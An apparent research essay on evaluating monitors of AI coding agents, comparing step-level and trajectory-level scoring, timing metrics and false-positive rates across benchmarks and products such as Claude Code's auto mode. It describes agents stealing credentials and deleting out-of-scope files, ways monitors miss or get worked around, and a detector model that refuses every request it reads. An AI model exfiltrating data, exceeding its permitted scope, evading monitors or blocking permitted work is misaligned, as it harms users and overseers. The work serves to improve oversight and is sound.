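With only a trajectory-level label, a detector gets the same credit for an alarm over the migration guide at step 2 as for one that blocks the theft at step 9.

Whether the alarm at step 2 deserves that credit depends on what the alarm does. If a person reviews every flagged run from start to finish, they will find the theft wherever the alarm was. If the alarm shuts the agent down, it prevents the theft, though only by luck. But if the alarm blocks one action and lets the agent carry on, as in Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can work around the block and still send the passwords at step 9.

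Such lucky catches are rare when a detector's trajectory-level false-positive rate is low, but they can make up most of the catches if the detector flags most clean trajectories.

### A precedent in time-series data

Researchers who detect anomalies in time series, such as faults in sensor readings, had a similar problem with a scoring rule called point adjustment. Under this rule, a detector that flags any one moment of an unbroken anomaly gets credit for the whole anomaly. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) traces the rule to a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues and explains its rationale that one alert may be enough for people to react in time. In the paper's worked example, the adjustment raises the same detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

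The rule can give random guessing a high score. In a series of 10,000 readings with ten anomalies of 100 readings each, a detector that flags 3% of readings at random will hit at least one reading in about 95% of anomalies. Its F1 is about 0.05 without the adjustment and 0.86 with it. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), Kim and colleagues found the same effect on real benchmarks, where random scores got the highest adjusted F1 on most datasets and the lowest ordinary F1.

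Point adjustment gives credit for a whole anomaly at a time but counts false alarms one reading at a time. An agent benchmark would repeat the mistake if it reported detections per trajectory and false alarms per step. Counting both per trajectory avoids this when runs are equally long, but it still doesn't show whether an alarm came at a bad step.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a stricter variant of point adjustment that counts an anomaly as detected only if an alarm comes within its first *k* steps. Random guessing does much worse under this rule. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tests several replacements for point adjustment. A random detector did badly on all of them when it had one attempt, but under one metric, the best of three random attempts came within 10% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the data series. Researchers who try many settings and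 report the best one could get a similar boost.

### StepShield's three measures

Felicia and colleagues use a window of this kind for agents. Let *r* be the labelled onset step of a bad run and *d* the step of the detector's first alarm. StepShield has three timing measures:

- Early intervention rate = (detected bad runs with *r* ≤ *d* ≤ *r* + *k*) / (all detected bad runs)
- Intervention gap = average of (*d* − *r*) over all detected bad runs
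- Tokens saved = average of (tokens from step *d* to the end) / (tokens from step *r* to the end)

The window *k* is normally 3, so an alarm counts as early if it falls on the onset step or one of the next three. A negative gap means the detector fired before the onset. The average for tokens saved includes only runs where the alarm came at the onset or later.

The table applies the first two measures to three imagined detectors on the migration run, where the onset is at step 4. The early intervention rate on a single run can only be 1 or 0.

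| First alarm | Trajectory-level result | Intervention gap | Early intervention rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 2, reads the migration guide | Caught | −2 | 0 |
| Step 7, copies the credentials | Caught | +3 | 1 |
| Step 12, reports success | Caught | +8 | 0 |

If every step has the same number of tokens, the alarm at step 7 saves six of the nine steps from the onset onwards, or 67%, and the alarm at step 12 saves one, or 11%. That average excludes the alarm at step 2.

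### Alarms on harmless code

Felicia and colleagues tested four detectors on 108 bad trajectories and 108 matched clean ones, built from incident templates not used during development. Each detector read the runs one step at a time and judged every action before the agent carried it out. The AI judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and the combined detector called it only for steps where the text patterns gave an uncertain result.

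| Detector | Bad runs caught | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| 23 kinds of policy constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |
| AI judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| Text patterns, then AI judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |

The text patterns caught almost as many bad runs as the AI judge, but on average they raised the alarm five steps before the misbehaviour began. They matched code that also appears in ordinary work. Their early intervention rate of 0.23 was no better than the paper's 0.24 for an alarm at a random step. Adding the AI judge helped only partly, because the patterns could still raise an alarm on their own.

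The AI judge's median gap was zero, and 93% of its alarms came at the onset or later. It did worst on the kinds of misbehaviour closest to the migration run. Its early intervention rate was 0.78 for data theft and 0.72 for agents that gave themselves extra permissions, compared with 1.00 for destructive actions. Each category had only about 18 bad runs, so one run could move these figures by five or six percentage points.

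According to the paper, accuracy, recall and F1 can't show the difference in timing between the text patterns and the AI judge. That is true of recall, but the patterns' accuracy was 54%, against the judge's 95%. The patterns also flagged 77.8% of clean runs, which is enough to reject them without step labels. Timing measures would be more useful for a detector that rarely flags clean runs but reacts to the wrong things in bad ones.

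The chance level of 0.24 also looks too low. Given how StepShield draws its run lengths and onsets, a randomly chosen step should fall in the window about a third of the time, so the text patterns may have scored worse than chance.

The score expected from guessing also varies with the length of the run. Picking a step at random would score about 0.56 on runs of 3 to 8 steps and 0.22 on runs of 15 to 20. On a larger set of 639 bad and 639 clean runs, the AI judge scored 0.71 on the short runs and 0.47 on the long ones. Compared with chance, the judge did much better on the long runs, although Felicia and colleagues conclude that long runs are harder.

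The larger set gave quite different results. The AI judge caught only 62% of bad runs and flagged 36.4% of clean ones, compared with 18.6% of clean ones for the text patterns. Felicia and colleagues explain that the clean runs came from the templates they had used to develop the patterns. This explains the patterns' improvement better than the judge's decline. The judge still had the better early intervention rate, at 0.59 against 0.26. Its advantage in timing is therefore more reliable than its 5.6% false-positive rate.

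The text patterns also seem to have failed differently on this set. Widening the window from three steps to ten raised their early intervention rate from 0.26 to 0.58. At least 58% of their alarms must therefore have come at the onset or later, many too late for the three-step window.

### What the early intervention rate leaves out

The early intervention rate ignores bad runs that a detector misses, so a detector that catches only one bad run in a hundred can have a perfect score. Among the AI judges, OpenAI's o4-mini had a higher rate than GPT-4.1-mini, 0.97 against 0.89, but caught only 88% of bad runs. Multiplying the early intervention rate by the share of bad runs caught gives the share of all bad runs caught in the window, which is about 85% for both models. Felicia and colleagues recommend reporting this product alongside the rate, and it's the better number to compare.

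Only the first alarm counts, so the early intervention rate also partly measures false alarms. If a detector always recognises the onset but has a 10% chance of a false alarm at each harmless step before it, its early intervention rate for an onset at step *r* is 0.9^(*r* − 1). That is 0.73 for an onset at step 4 and 0.43 for one at step 9. The AI judge's rate on the larger set fell in a similar way, from 0.68 for onsets in the first quarter of a run to 0.49 for those in the last quarter. The paper attributes this fall to late onsets leaving less context to judge them by, but accumulated false alarms could produce the same pattern.

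Scoring only the first alarm makes sense if that alarm ends the run, but it's too harsh for a detector that blocks single actions. If such a detector wrongly blocks step 2 and then correctly blocks step 9, it has prevented the theft and caused only a small interruption, but its early intervention rate is 0.

The result also depends on which step the annotator labels as the onset. If the annotator of the migration run picks step 9 instead of step 4, the window covers steps 9 to 12.

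| First alarm | Onset at step 4 | Onset at step 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 7, copies the credentials | Gap +3, early | Gap −2, no credit |
| Step 12, reports success | Gap +8, late | Gap +3, early |

With the later onset, the alarm that would have kept the passwords on the machine gets no credit. The alarm on the final report counts as early intervention, even though it comes three steps after the passwords left. The window has a fixed length, regardless of when the harm happens.

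Felicia and colleagues acknowledge that the early intervention rate depends on accurate onset labels, and suggest tokens saved as a substitute when those labels aren't available. But tokens saved is also measured from the onset, so it needs those labels too. It also counts all tokens equally, so an alarm at step 10 would save a third of the tokens from step 4 onwards, even though it would come too late to protect any of the passwords.

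### Credit for early warnings

Lin and colleagues credit early alarms, which StepShield rejects. They measure the share of bad runs in which the first alarm comes strictly before the first hazard step. On the SafetyDrift benchmark, DreamGuard did this in 96.3% of bad runs, with an average lead of 3.63 steps. *SafetyDrift* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also counts early warning as a strength. Its monitor caught 94.7% of violations, flagged 11.8% of safe runs and gave 3.7 steps of warning. A keyword monitor caught 44.7%, because it could react only when the agent called a dangerous tool, which was often too late.

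Early warning matters most when harm builds up gradually, because the agent may already have collected everything it needs by the hazard step. But the DreamGuard measure gives no credit for an alarm at the hazard step, even though blocking that action prevents the harm. If the migration run's first hazard is step 9, a detector that blocks the theft gets no credit, while one that flags the migration guide gets credit for seven steps of warning.

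Indiscriminate alarms therefore raise this score. Lin and colleagues tested a version of DreamGuard that skipped the first stage of training. On the ASSE-Security benchmark, it raised an alarm before the hazard in 63.0% of bad runs, compared with 34.8% for the full detector, but it also flagged 92.0% of safe runs, compared with 9.8%. Their table of timing results leaves out false-positive rates, so readers have to look elsewhere in the paper to tell whether a detector anticipates hazards or simply flags most runs.

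Testing a detector on a safe run with the same opening as the harmful one can show whether an early warning was justified. Gu and colleagues point out that in their paired training runs, an alarm on any shared step would also stop the harmless version. If a detector earns points for warning at step 4 of the migration run, it should lose as many for warning in harmless runs with the same first four steps. This test requires runs whose openings match, but it doesn't require agreement on when the misbehaviour began.

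### StepSafe's alarms relative to the harm

Gu and colleagues analyse timing in 1,260 unsafe trajectories by comparing the first alarm with the last preventable step instead of the onset. They argue that people can disagree about when the evidence became strong enough to intervene, while the irreversible action is fixed.

The larger StepSafe model, with 8 billion parameters, raised its first alarm at the right step in 29.3% of runs, raised it earlier in 59.8%, and missed the harm in 10.9%. The best of the other openly available detectors raised its first alarm at the right step in 22.1% of runs. Only AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, which flag most runs, missed fewer harms.

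Gu and colleagues call an alarm timely if it comes at the last preventable step or one step before, because it then interrupts at most one harmless action. They published a full breakdown for the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version at different stages of development. "Missed" includes alarms that came after the harm.

| Training | Two or more steps early | One step early | At the last preventable step | Missed |
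| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step scores only (SAPO) | 22.8% | 30.0% | 26.9% | 20.2% |
| Plus a teacher that sees the violation | 21.5% | 28.8% | 29.3% | 20.4% |
| Plus rules from its own false alarms | 19.5% | 29.4% | 29.7% | 21.3% |

The additions made the detector intervene later. The share of timely alarms rose from 56.9% to 59.1%, but the share of missed harms also rose by about one percentage point. The shift is small, and it's an improvement only if avoiding interruptions to harmless work matters enough to justify the extra misses.

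"Two or more steps early" also includes some correct decisions. With landmarks at steps 4, 7 and 9 of the migration run, StepSafe's training rewards "stop" at step 7, when the agent copies the credentials. The timing analysis counts this as too early because it comes two steps before the theft. Gu and colleagues therefore also measure the distance from the first "stop" to the boundary, the first unsafe action. It averaged 2.10 steps with step scores only and 1.94 for the finished detector, which is still large for the short runs in these benchmarks.

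The graded step scores had a clearer effect on timing. In a comparison without the imitation stage, a detector trained with graded scores placed its first "stop" exactly at the boundary in 30.7% of unsafe runs, compared with 26.5% for a detector trained with right-or-wrong scores. The two had nearly the same *J*, so the trajectory-level score did not reflect this difference.

A deadline alone is a weak test of timing, because alarms on harmless early steps also meet it. When Gu and colleagues applied one to check their labels, the ranking of their 14 detectors barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.991, but this doesn't show that the detectors reacted to the right actions. A deadline does identify detectors that react too late. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a classifier built to recognise harmful text, flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs but only 24.4% by the deadline.

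### Finding the bad step in a finished run

A detector that reads a finished run has no deadline, but an investigator still needs it to point to the right step. *HINTBench* tests this by asking models to list the risky steps and say what went wrong at each. The scoring allows a three-step tolerance, but Wang and colleagues number every message in their prompts, including tool results, so this may amount to only one action on either side. Each answer can match only one label, and the strict score also requires the right type of failure.

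The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers that match a label) and recall (the share of labels that an answer matches). If the labels for the migration run are steps 4, 7 and 9, all goal violations, a model that lists steps 7 and 9 as goal violations has a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%, for an F1 of 80. If the model calls step 9 a procedural failure instead, the strict F1 falls to 40, even though the model found the theft.

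These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best trajectory-level score in the main comparison, and for people trained on the guidelines:

| Task | Humans | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether the run is risky | 91.0 | 80.3 |
| Locate the risky steps | 89.6 | 58.2 |
| Locate them and name one of five types | 81.6 | 45.9 |
| Locate them and name one of twelve subtypes | 73.2 | 36.1 |

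Claude Opus 4.6 had the best strict score with twelve subtypes in the main comparison, at 36.7. It scored 37.9 with extended reasoning switched off, so the extra reasoning didn't help.

The drop from 80.3 to 36.1 overstates how badly the model locates steps. The first row averages the F1 scores for safe and risky runs, so it isn't on the same scale as the others, and half of the drop comes from naming the subtype. The human results are a better guide. People scored almost as well at locating risky steps as at judging whole runs, while the model scored 22 points lower. It evidently recognised many runs as risky without being able to locate the risk.

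Locating the cause of ordinary agent failures also seems hard. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites earlier work on systems with several agents, which identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases but the step responsible in only 14.2%.

Wang and colleagues cut risky runs off just after the first risky action and tested GPT-5.5 on these prefixes and an equal number from safe runs. GPT-5.5 flagged 85.5% of the complete risky runs but only 45.0% of the risky prefixes. Its false alarms also fell, from 40.4% of complete safe runs to 13.0% of safe prefixes, so part of the drop came from flagging less often overall. Even so, GPT-5.5 flagged at least two-fifths of the risky runs only when later steps were included, and trajectory-level scoring counts all of those as correct detections.

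## Comparing detectors that judge steps with detectors that judge whole trajectories

Changing the unit of measurement can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose detectors A and B check the same 1,000 benign trajectories of 50 steps each. A wrongly flags 0.5% of the steps, scattered at random. B wrongly flags 1% of the steps, all within 5% of the trajectories.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
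| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps flagged | 250 (0.5%) | 500 (1%) |
| Trajectories with at least one flag | 222 (22%) | 50 (5%) |
| Flags per affected trajectory | 1.1 | 10 |

A's false-positive rate is half of B's per step and more than four times B's per trajectory. Which detector is more disruptive depends on what happens after an alarm. If a reviewer reads every flagged trajectory once, A causes 222 reviews and B causes 50. If every alarm interrupts a user, A causes 250 interruptions and B causes 500.

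The ranking of two detectors by catch rate can also reverse depending on whether steps or trajectories are counted. Suppose every bad trajectory has four bad steps. Detector A catches each bad step with a probability of one half, independently, so it catches 50% of bad steps and flags 94% of bad trajectories. Detector B catches all four bad steps in 60% of bad trajectories and none in the rest, so its catch rate is 60% for both steps and trajectories.

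| Units | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catches per trajectory, false alarms per step | 94% and 0.5% | 60% and 1% |
| Catches per step, false alarms per trajectory | 50% and 22% | 60% and 5% |

A does better than B on both measures in the first row and worse on both in the second. Researchers could easily publish the first row's result by accident if they used bad runs with trajectory-level labels and took their benign data from a log of ordinary tool calls.

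### Putting both detectors on the same footing

A fair comparison requires the same unit for both false-positive rates and the same benign trajectories for setting both thresholds. To match B's rate of 5% per trajectory, A would have to flag only about 0.1% of steps, a fifth of its current rate. A would catch less misbehaviour at that stricter threshold, and this lower catch rate should be compared with B's. The StepSafe comparison ran every detector as a live monitor on the same trajectories, but each detector kept its own balance of misses and false alarms.

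The comparison also needs a stated deadline for the alarm. If the alarm must come by the time of the harmful action, a detector that reads only finished runs catches none in time, so researchers can report both the share of harmful runs caught in time and the share caught at all. *Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026) tested one detector model both ways on agents that operate a computer through its screen. At a false-positive rate of 3% per trajectory, the model caught 97% of harmful runs when it read them whole and 71% when it had to raise the alarm in time.

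Both detectors should receive the same kinds of information, apart from the later steps that a live detector can't have, because the effect of extra information is hard to predict. When Anthropic gave auto mode's detector the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

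The two kinds of detector can also need very different amounts of compute. If every step adds the same amount of text, a detector that rereads the whole prefix before each of 50 steps processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 steps' worth of text. A detector that reads the finished run once processes 50, about 1/25 as much. Storing the already processed prefix reduces the compute needed for rereading. Anthropic does this between auto mode's two stages, whose inputs differ only in the final instruction. Researchers should still report the compute used per trajectory, or give both detectors the same amount. With equal compute, the whole-trajectory detector could use a larger model or read the run several times independently.

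A confidence interval for the difference between the two detectors' catch rates has to account for the similarity between steps in the same trajectory. The usual method is to draw whole trajectories at random with replacement, reset both detectors' thresholds on the benign trajectories drawn, and recalculate the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the 95% interval. Each draw should use the same trajectories for both detectors, so that an unusually hard sample affects both.

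Treating Detector B's 50,000 steps as independent gives an interval of 0.9% to 1.1% for its false-positive rate per step. Resampling trajectories instead gives about 0.7% to 1.3%, which is three times as wide, because all 500 false alarms came from 50 trajectories.

### Six detectors on MonitoringBenchHonest

MonitoringBenchHonest tests six language models as detectors on 550 harmful and 550 benign trajectories. The dataset is meant for settings where each false alarm is a serious problem, so the false-positive rates matter as much as the catch rates. The last column gives *J*, the catch rate minus the false-positive rate.

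| Detector | Harmful trajectories caught | Benign trajectories flagged | *J* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 31.5% | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 86.0% | 20.4% | 65.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 2.4% | 83.4 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 11.8% | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.5% | 3.1% | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.7% | 7.6% | 7.1 |

Some of these comparisons are easy. Kimi K3 caught more harmful runs than the bottom three detectors and flagged fewer benign ones. It caught 472 harmful runs and raised 13 false alarms, while Qwen3.8 27B caught 473 and raised 112.

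Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna are harder to compare because their false-alarm rates differ so much. Luna caught 35 more harmful runs but raised 160 more false alarms, flagging 31.5% of benign runs compared with Kimi K3's 2.4%. Kimi K3 might catch just as many harmful runs if its threshold were low enough to match Luna's false-alarm rate, and Luna might catch far fewer if it were limited to Kimi K3's.

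The table does limit how the two detectors could compare at the same false-positive rate. Kimi K3 could reach Luna's false-positive rate by flagging a random 30% of the trajectories it currently lets through. That would raise its catch rate to 90%, so a sensible use of its scores should catch at least 90%, and perhaps more than Luna's 92.5%. Luna could lower its false-positive rate to 2.4% by keeping a random one in 13 of its alarms, which would leave a catch rate of 7%. Luna's catch rate at that false-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 92.5%. The results don't show which detector is better at telling harmful runs from benign ones until both are set to the same false-positive rate.

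A company that had to use one of the two detectors exactly as tested would probably still choose Kimi K3. In 100,000 trajectories, of which 100 are harmful, Luna would catch about seven more harmful trajectories than Kimi K3 but raise about 29,000 more false alarms.

Matching the rates wouldn't remove the sampling error. If the runs are independent, Kimi K3's 13 false alarms in 550 benign runs are consistent with a true rate of about 1.4% to 4.0%. The runs probably aren't independent, because they cover only 116 tasks and a detector that wrongly flags one run of a task may well wrongly flag the others. Resampling by task, with all the runs of each task kept together, would give a more accurate interval.

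This comparison could include a step detector if each trajectory's score were its highest step score. The harmful runs are slightly longer, which would give the step detector a small advantage. For example, a detector that flagged 1% of steps at random would catch 24% of harmful runs and flag 22% of benign ones. But the labels cover whole trajectories, so the comparison couldn't require detectors to flag harmful runs by a deadline.

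### Why auto mode missed 17% in one test and 81% in another

Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found a miss rate of 81%. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 software operations tasks in which an agent cancels jobs, restarts services, or cleans up files and code branches. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran the same tasks with a newer version of Claude Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

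| Test | Source of the actions | Why an action counted as bad | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Employees' real sessions | An employee denied it, or somebody flagged it later | 17% of 52 |
| Ji and colleagues | AmPermBench tasks | A language model labelled it out of scope | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues | AmPermBench tasks, newer version | It affected a target outside the benchmark's permitted set | 54% of 24 |
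| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | The same 24 actions | The same | 8% of 24 |

The first difference is in the actions. Anthropic's 52 actions all came from sessions where somebody had objected or noticed a problem, which favours actions that look wrong to a person. Many AmPermBench requests leave the agent to work out which targets to act on. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers, without saying whose files. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the detector approved the deletion.

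The second difference is in the labels. According to Yang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across three products broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. A detector can't enforce an ownership rule it hasn't been given. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the limits to each request, Claude Code's miss rate on the same 24 actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate on permitted actions fell from 42% to 2%. The sentence came from the same reference answers as the labels, so the 8% is the miss rate when the detector has a complete rule, which users rarely write.

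All these rates are per action, but they don't all count the same actions. In the test by Ji and colleagues, many actions that changed something bypassed the detector. An out-of-scope action that bypasses the detector is a miss for auto mode as a whole, but not an error in the detector's judgement. Yang and colleagues counted only calls that reached the detector, which may explain part of the drop from 81% to 54%. They also treated a call as one action however many targets it named, so a call that deleted fifty wrong files counted the same as a call that deleted one. None of the four figures measures the share of sessions that end in harm.

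The 17% and 81% miss rates can both be right. If 90% of the bad actions in real use resembled Anthropic's sample and 10% resembled AmPermBench, auto mode would miss about 23% of them. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since even the newer version's 13 misses out of 24 imply a miss rate of at least about 35%.

Unfair labels don't fully explain the high figure. Anthropic lists examples of what auto mode should block, and two of them closely resemble AmPermBench tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and it starts deleting branches on the shared server. In the other, the user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Anthropic instructs the detector to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, approving the deletion of a colleague's files is a mistake even if the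 user never mentioned ownership. However, Anthropic also says the detector targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. AmPermBench could count restarting the wrong service inside that environment as out of scope even if the action is none of these.

### The same detector with different prompts and test cases

Yang and colleagues also tested Codex, which missed 93% of out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code, which missed 80%. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the three products, because each detector judged only its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions, and Codex's agent proposed 84. False alarm rates ranged from 10% of permitted actions for Codex to 37% for Claude Code. None of the three detectors blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

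For a fairer test, Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same 227 actions and instructions, without the added limits. The models missed between 29% and 87% of the out-of-scope actions. The setting that best separated these from the permitted actions missed 29% of them and blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

Both tests included GPT-5.6 Luna. As the detector inside Codex, it missed 93% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% of permitted ones. Under the common instructions, it missed 36% and blocked 37%. The second test included actions from all three products, so the instructions may not account for the whole change. Still, the change suggests that Luna's 31.5% false-positive rate on MonitoringBenchHonest could depend a good deal on the prompt.

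A stronger model can also seem to improve a detector without judging actions more accurately. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's detector with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But Opus refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another benchmark, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. Comparing the two models at the same false-positive rate would have revealed the problem.

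Giving the detectors tool results and details of each target, such as its owner, had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. Details about a file's owner are useful mainly when the detector has also been told that ownership matters. Once the requests stated the limits, the same information helped much more consistently, and the average miss rate across the models fell from 9% to 1%.

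Results also varied between runs of the same detector. Claude Code's default detector judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A single run of each detector is therefore weak evidence that two detectors differ slightly, even when they judge identical actions.

The source of the test cases also affects the measured miss rate for deliberate sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute kept the detector and tasks fixed and varied only how it produced the harmful examples. The miss rate ranged from 0.2% (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*) to 23% (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*).

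### Stopping an action or reading the whole run

The main argument for a step detector is that it can prevent harm. If it blocks step 9 of the migration run, the passwords stay inside the company. A detector that reads the finished run can only report that they have leaked. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a weaker detector that could act before each step improved safety more than the best detector that worked afterwards.

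The reply is that a late alarm still has value when somebody can undo the damage. The company can change the stolen passwords, perhaps before anyone uses them, but it can't make a published salary list secret again. Suppose there are 100 equally harmful runs. A step detector flags 70 of them in time and another 8 too late, while a whole-trajectory detector flags 90 after they finish. Let *r* be the share of late alarms that lead to a full repair. The numbers of runs in which the company avoids lasting harm are:

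Step detector: 70 + 8*r*

Whole-trajectory detector: 90*r*

The whole-trajectory detector does better only if *r* is above 70/82, or about 85%. That may be realistic for unreleased faulty code but seems optimistic for data theft. The calculation assumes that both detectors have the same false-positive rate per trajectory, but the consequences of a false alarm may also differ. A wrongly blocked action may make the agent retry once, while a wrongly flagged run may take a reviewer half an hour.

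Whole-trajectory detectors can recognise harmful combinations of harmless steps, such as publishing the salary list and then the staff directory. This is the best-known argument for using them, but step detectors can do the same unless their designers have restricted their input to recent steps or, as in auto mode, to user messages and tool calls.

A whole-trajectory detector can use the rest of the run as evidence, which no live detector can do. In the migration example, copying the credentials at step 7 could be a clumsy backup, but sending them out at step 9 and deleting the copy at step 10 make that explanation hard to believe. Later steps can also clear an agent of suspicion. If the agent had instead moved the copy into the company's password store at step 8, a reviewer would have much less reason to worry about step 7. A step detector has to judge step 7 before any of these later steps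 happen, so it will probably make more mistakes at the same false-positive rate.

Recorded runs also can't show what would happen after a step detector blocks an action. The agent might give up, find a safe alternative, or try the same thing with a different command. A recorded run can show whether the detector would have flagged a harmful step, but researchers need fresh runs with the detector switched on to find out whether blocking that step would have prevented the harm. Whole-trajectory detectors don't have this problem, because they don't affect the run they are judging.

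A company can use both kinds of detector, but together they usually raise more false alarms. If each detector flags 1% of benign trajectories, the pair flags between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they flag the same ones. To stay at 1% overall, at least one usually needs a stricter threshold. Whether the combination then beats the better detector alone depends on how many bad trajectories each catches that the other misses. Researchers can't work this out from the two separate catch rates, so they have to run both detectors on the same trajectories.

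### OpenAI's layers and the labels they would need

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI used a single reviewer, a GPT-5.4 model, to monitor its internal coding agents. The model read each session after it ended, including the tool use and the agent's internal reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. By October, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) listed four automated layers followed by a human response. The stated aim is for responders to intervene before an incident escalates.

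The table lists the labels needed to score each layer separately. The labels for layers 2 and 3 are a suggestion, because OpenAI's names for those layers don't make clear how the two divide the work.

| Layer | What it examines or does | Labels for scoring it separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activations | Step-level labels, or labels on shorter stretches of text, including from runs that raised no alarm |
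| 1: model-based reviewer | A model reviews the agent's behaviour | One verdict for each session or prefix it reads |
| 2: investigative agent | An agent looks into a case | A verdict on the case, and the steps that support it |
| 3: automated investigation | An automated system investigates further | The cause and extent of the incident, including any related runs |
| Human response | People decide what to do | Whether they acted correctly, and whether they acted before the harm |

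Scores for separate layers can be misleading if each layer passes on only the cases it finds suspicious. Here is an invented example with 100 bad trajectories and 100,000 benign ones:

| | Bad trajectories left | Benign trajectories left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by layer 0 | 95 | 10,000 |
| Also flagged by layer 1 | 86 | 500 |
| Also flagged by layer 2 | 82 | 50 |

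Layer 1 catches 91% of the bad trajectories it receives and flags 5% of the benign ones. But those benign trajectories are the 10,000 that the probes had already flagged as suspicious. On ordinary traffic, layer 1 would probably flag far fewer than 5%, so it would be unfair to compare that figure with the false-positive rate of another company's reviewer, measured on all traffic. Together, the three layers catch 82% of bad trajectories and flag 0.05% of benign ones.

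Auto mode's two stages can be separated in the same way. Based on the published figures, the second stage clears about 95% of the benign actions that the first stage flags, but it also wrongly clears about 11% of the flagged dangerous actions.

To score OpenAI's layers together, reviewers would have to label trajectories from all the traffic, including those that the probes let through. Labelling only the flagged cases shows how many alarms are real, but it can't reveal misses. Misses are hard to estimate because they are rare and the unflagged traffic is huge. Suppose the probes flag 10,000 of a million trajectories. Reviewers label 500 of the flagged ones and find 50 bad, which implies about 1,000 bad trajectories among the 10,000. They also label 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged trajectories and find one bad, which implies another 990. The estimated catch rate for the probes is then about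 50%. If they had found none in the unflagged sample, the estimate would have been 100%, and if they had found two, 34%.

Reviewers can reduce this uncertainty by labelling more of the unflagged trajectories that scored close to the threshold, then weighting each one to correct for the uneven sampling. This helps if the probes give most missed cases fairly high scores, but it does little for misbehaviour that the probes score like ordinary behaviour.

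OpenAI says its methods for evaluating the system include audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The audits are the natural source of labels for unflagged runs. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks can supply many more bad runs, but recorded incidents have already been detected, so they tend to leave out the kinds of misbehaviour that every layer misses.

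Scoring how well the whole system prevents harm also requires knowing when the harmful action and the response occurred. Suppose a probe flags step 7 of the migration run within a second, but the later layers take ten minutes to confirm it. Unless the agent has to wait for their result, it will have sent the passwords long before anyone responds.
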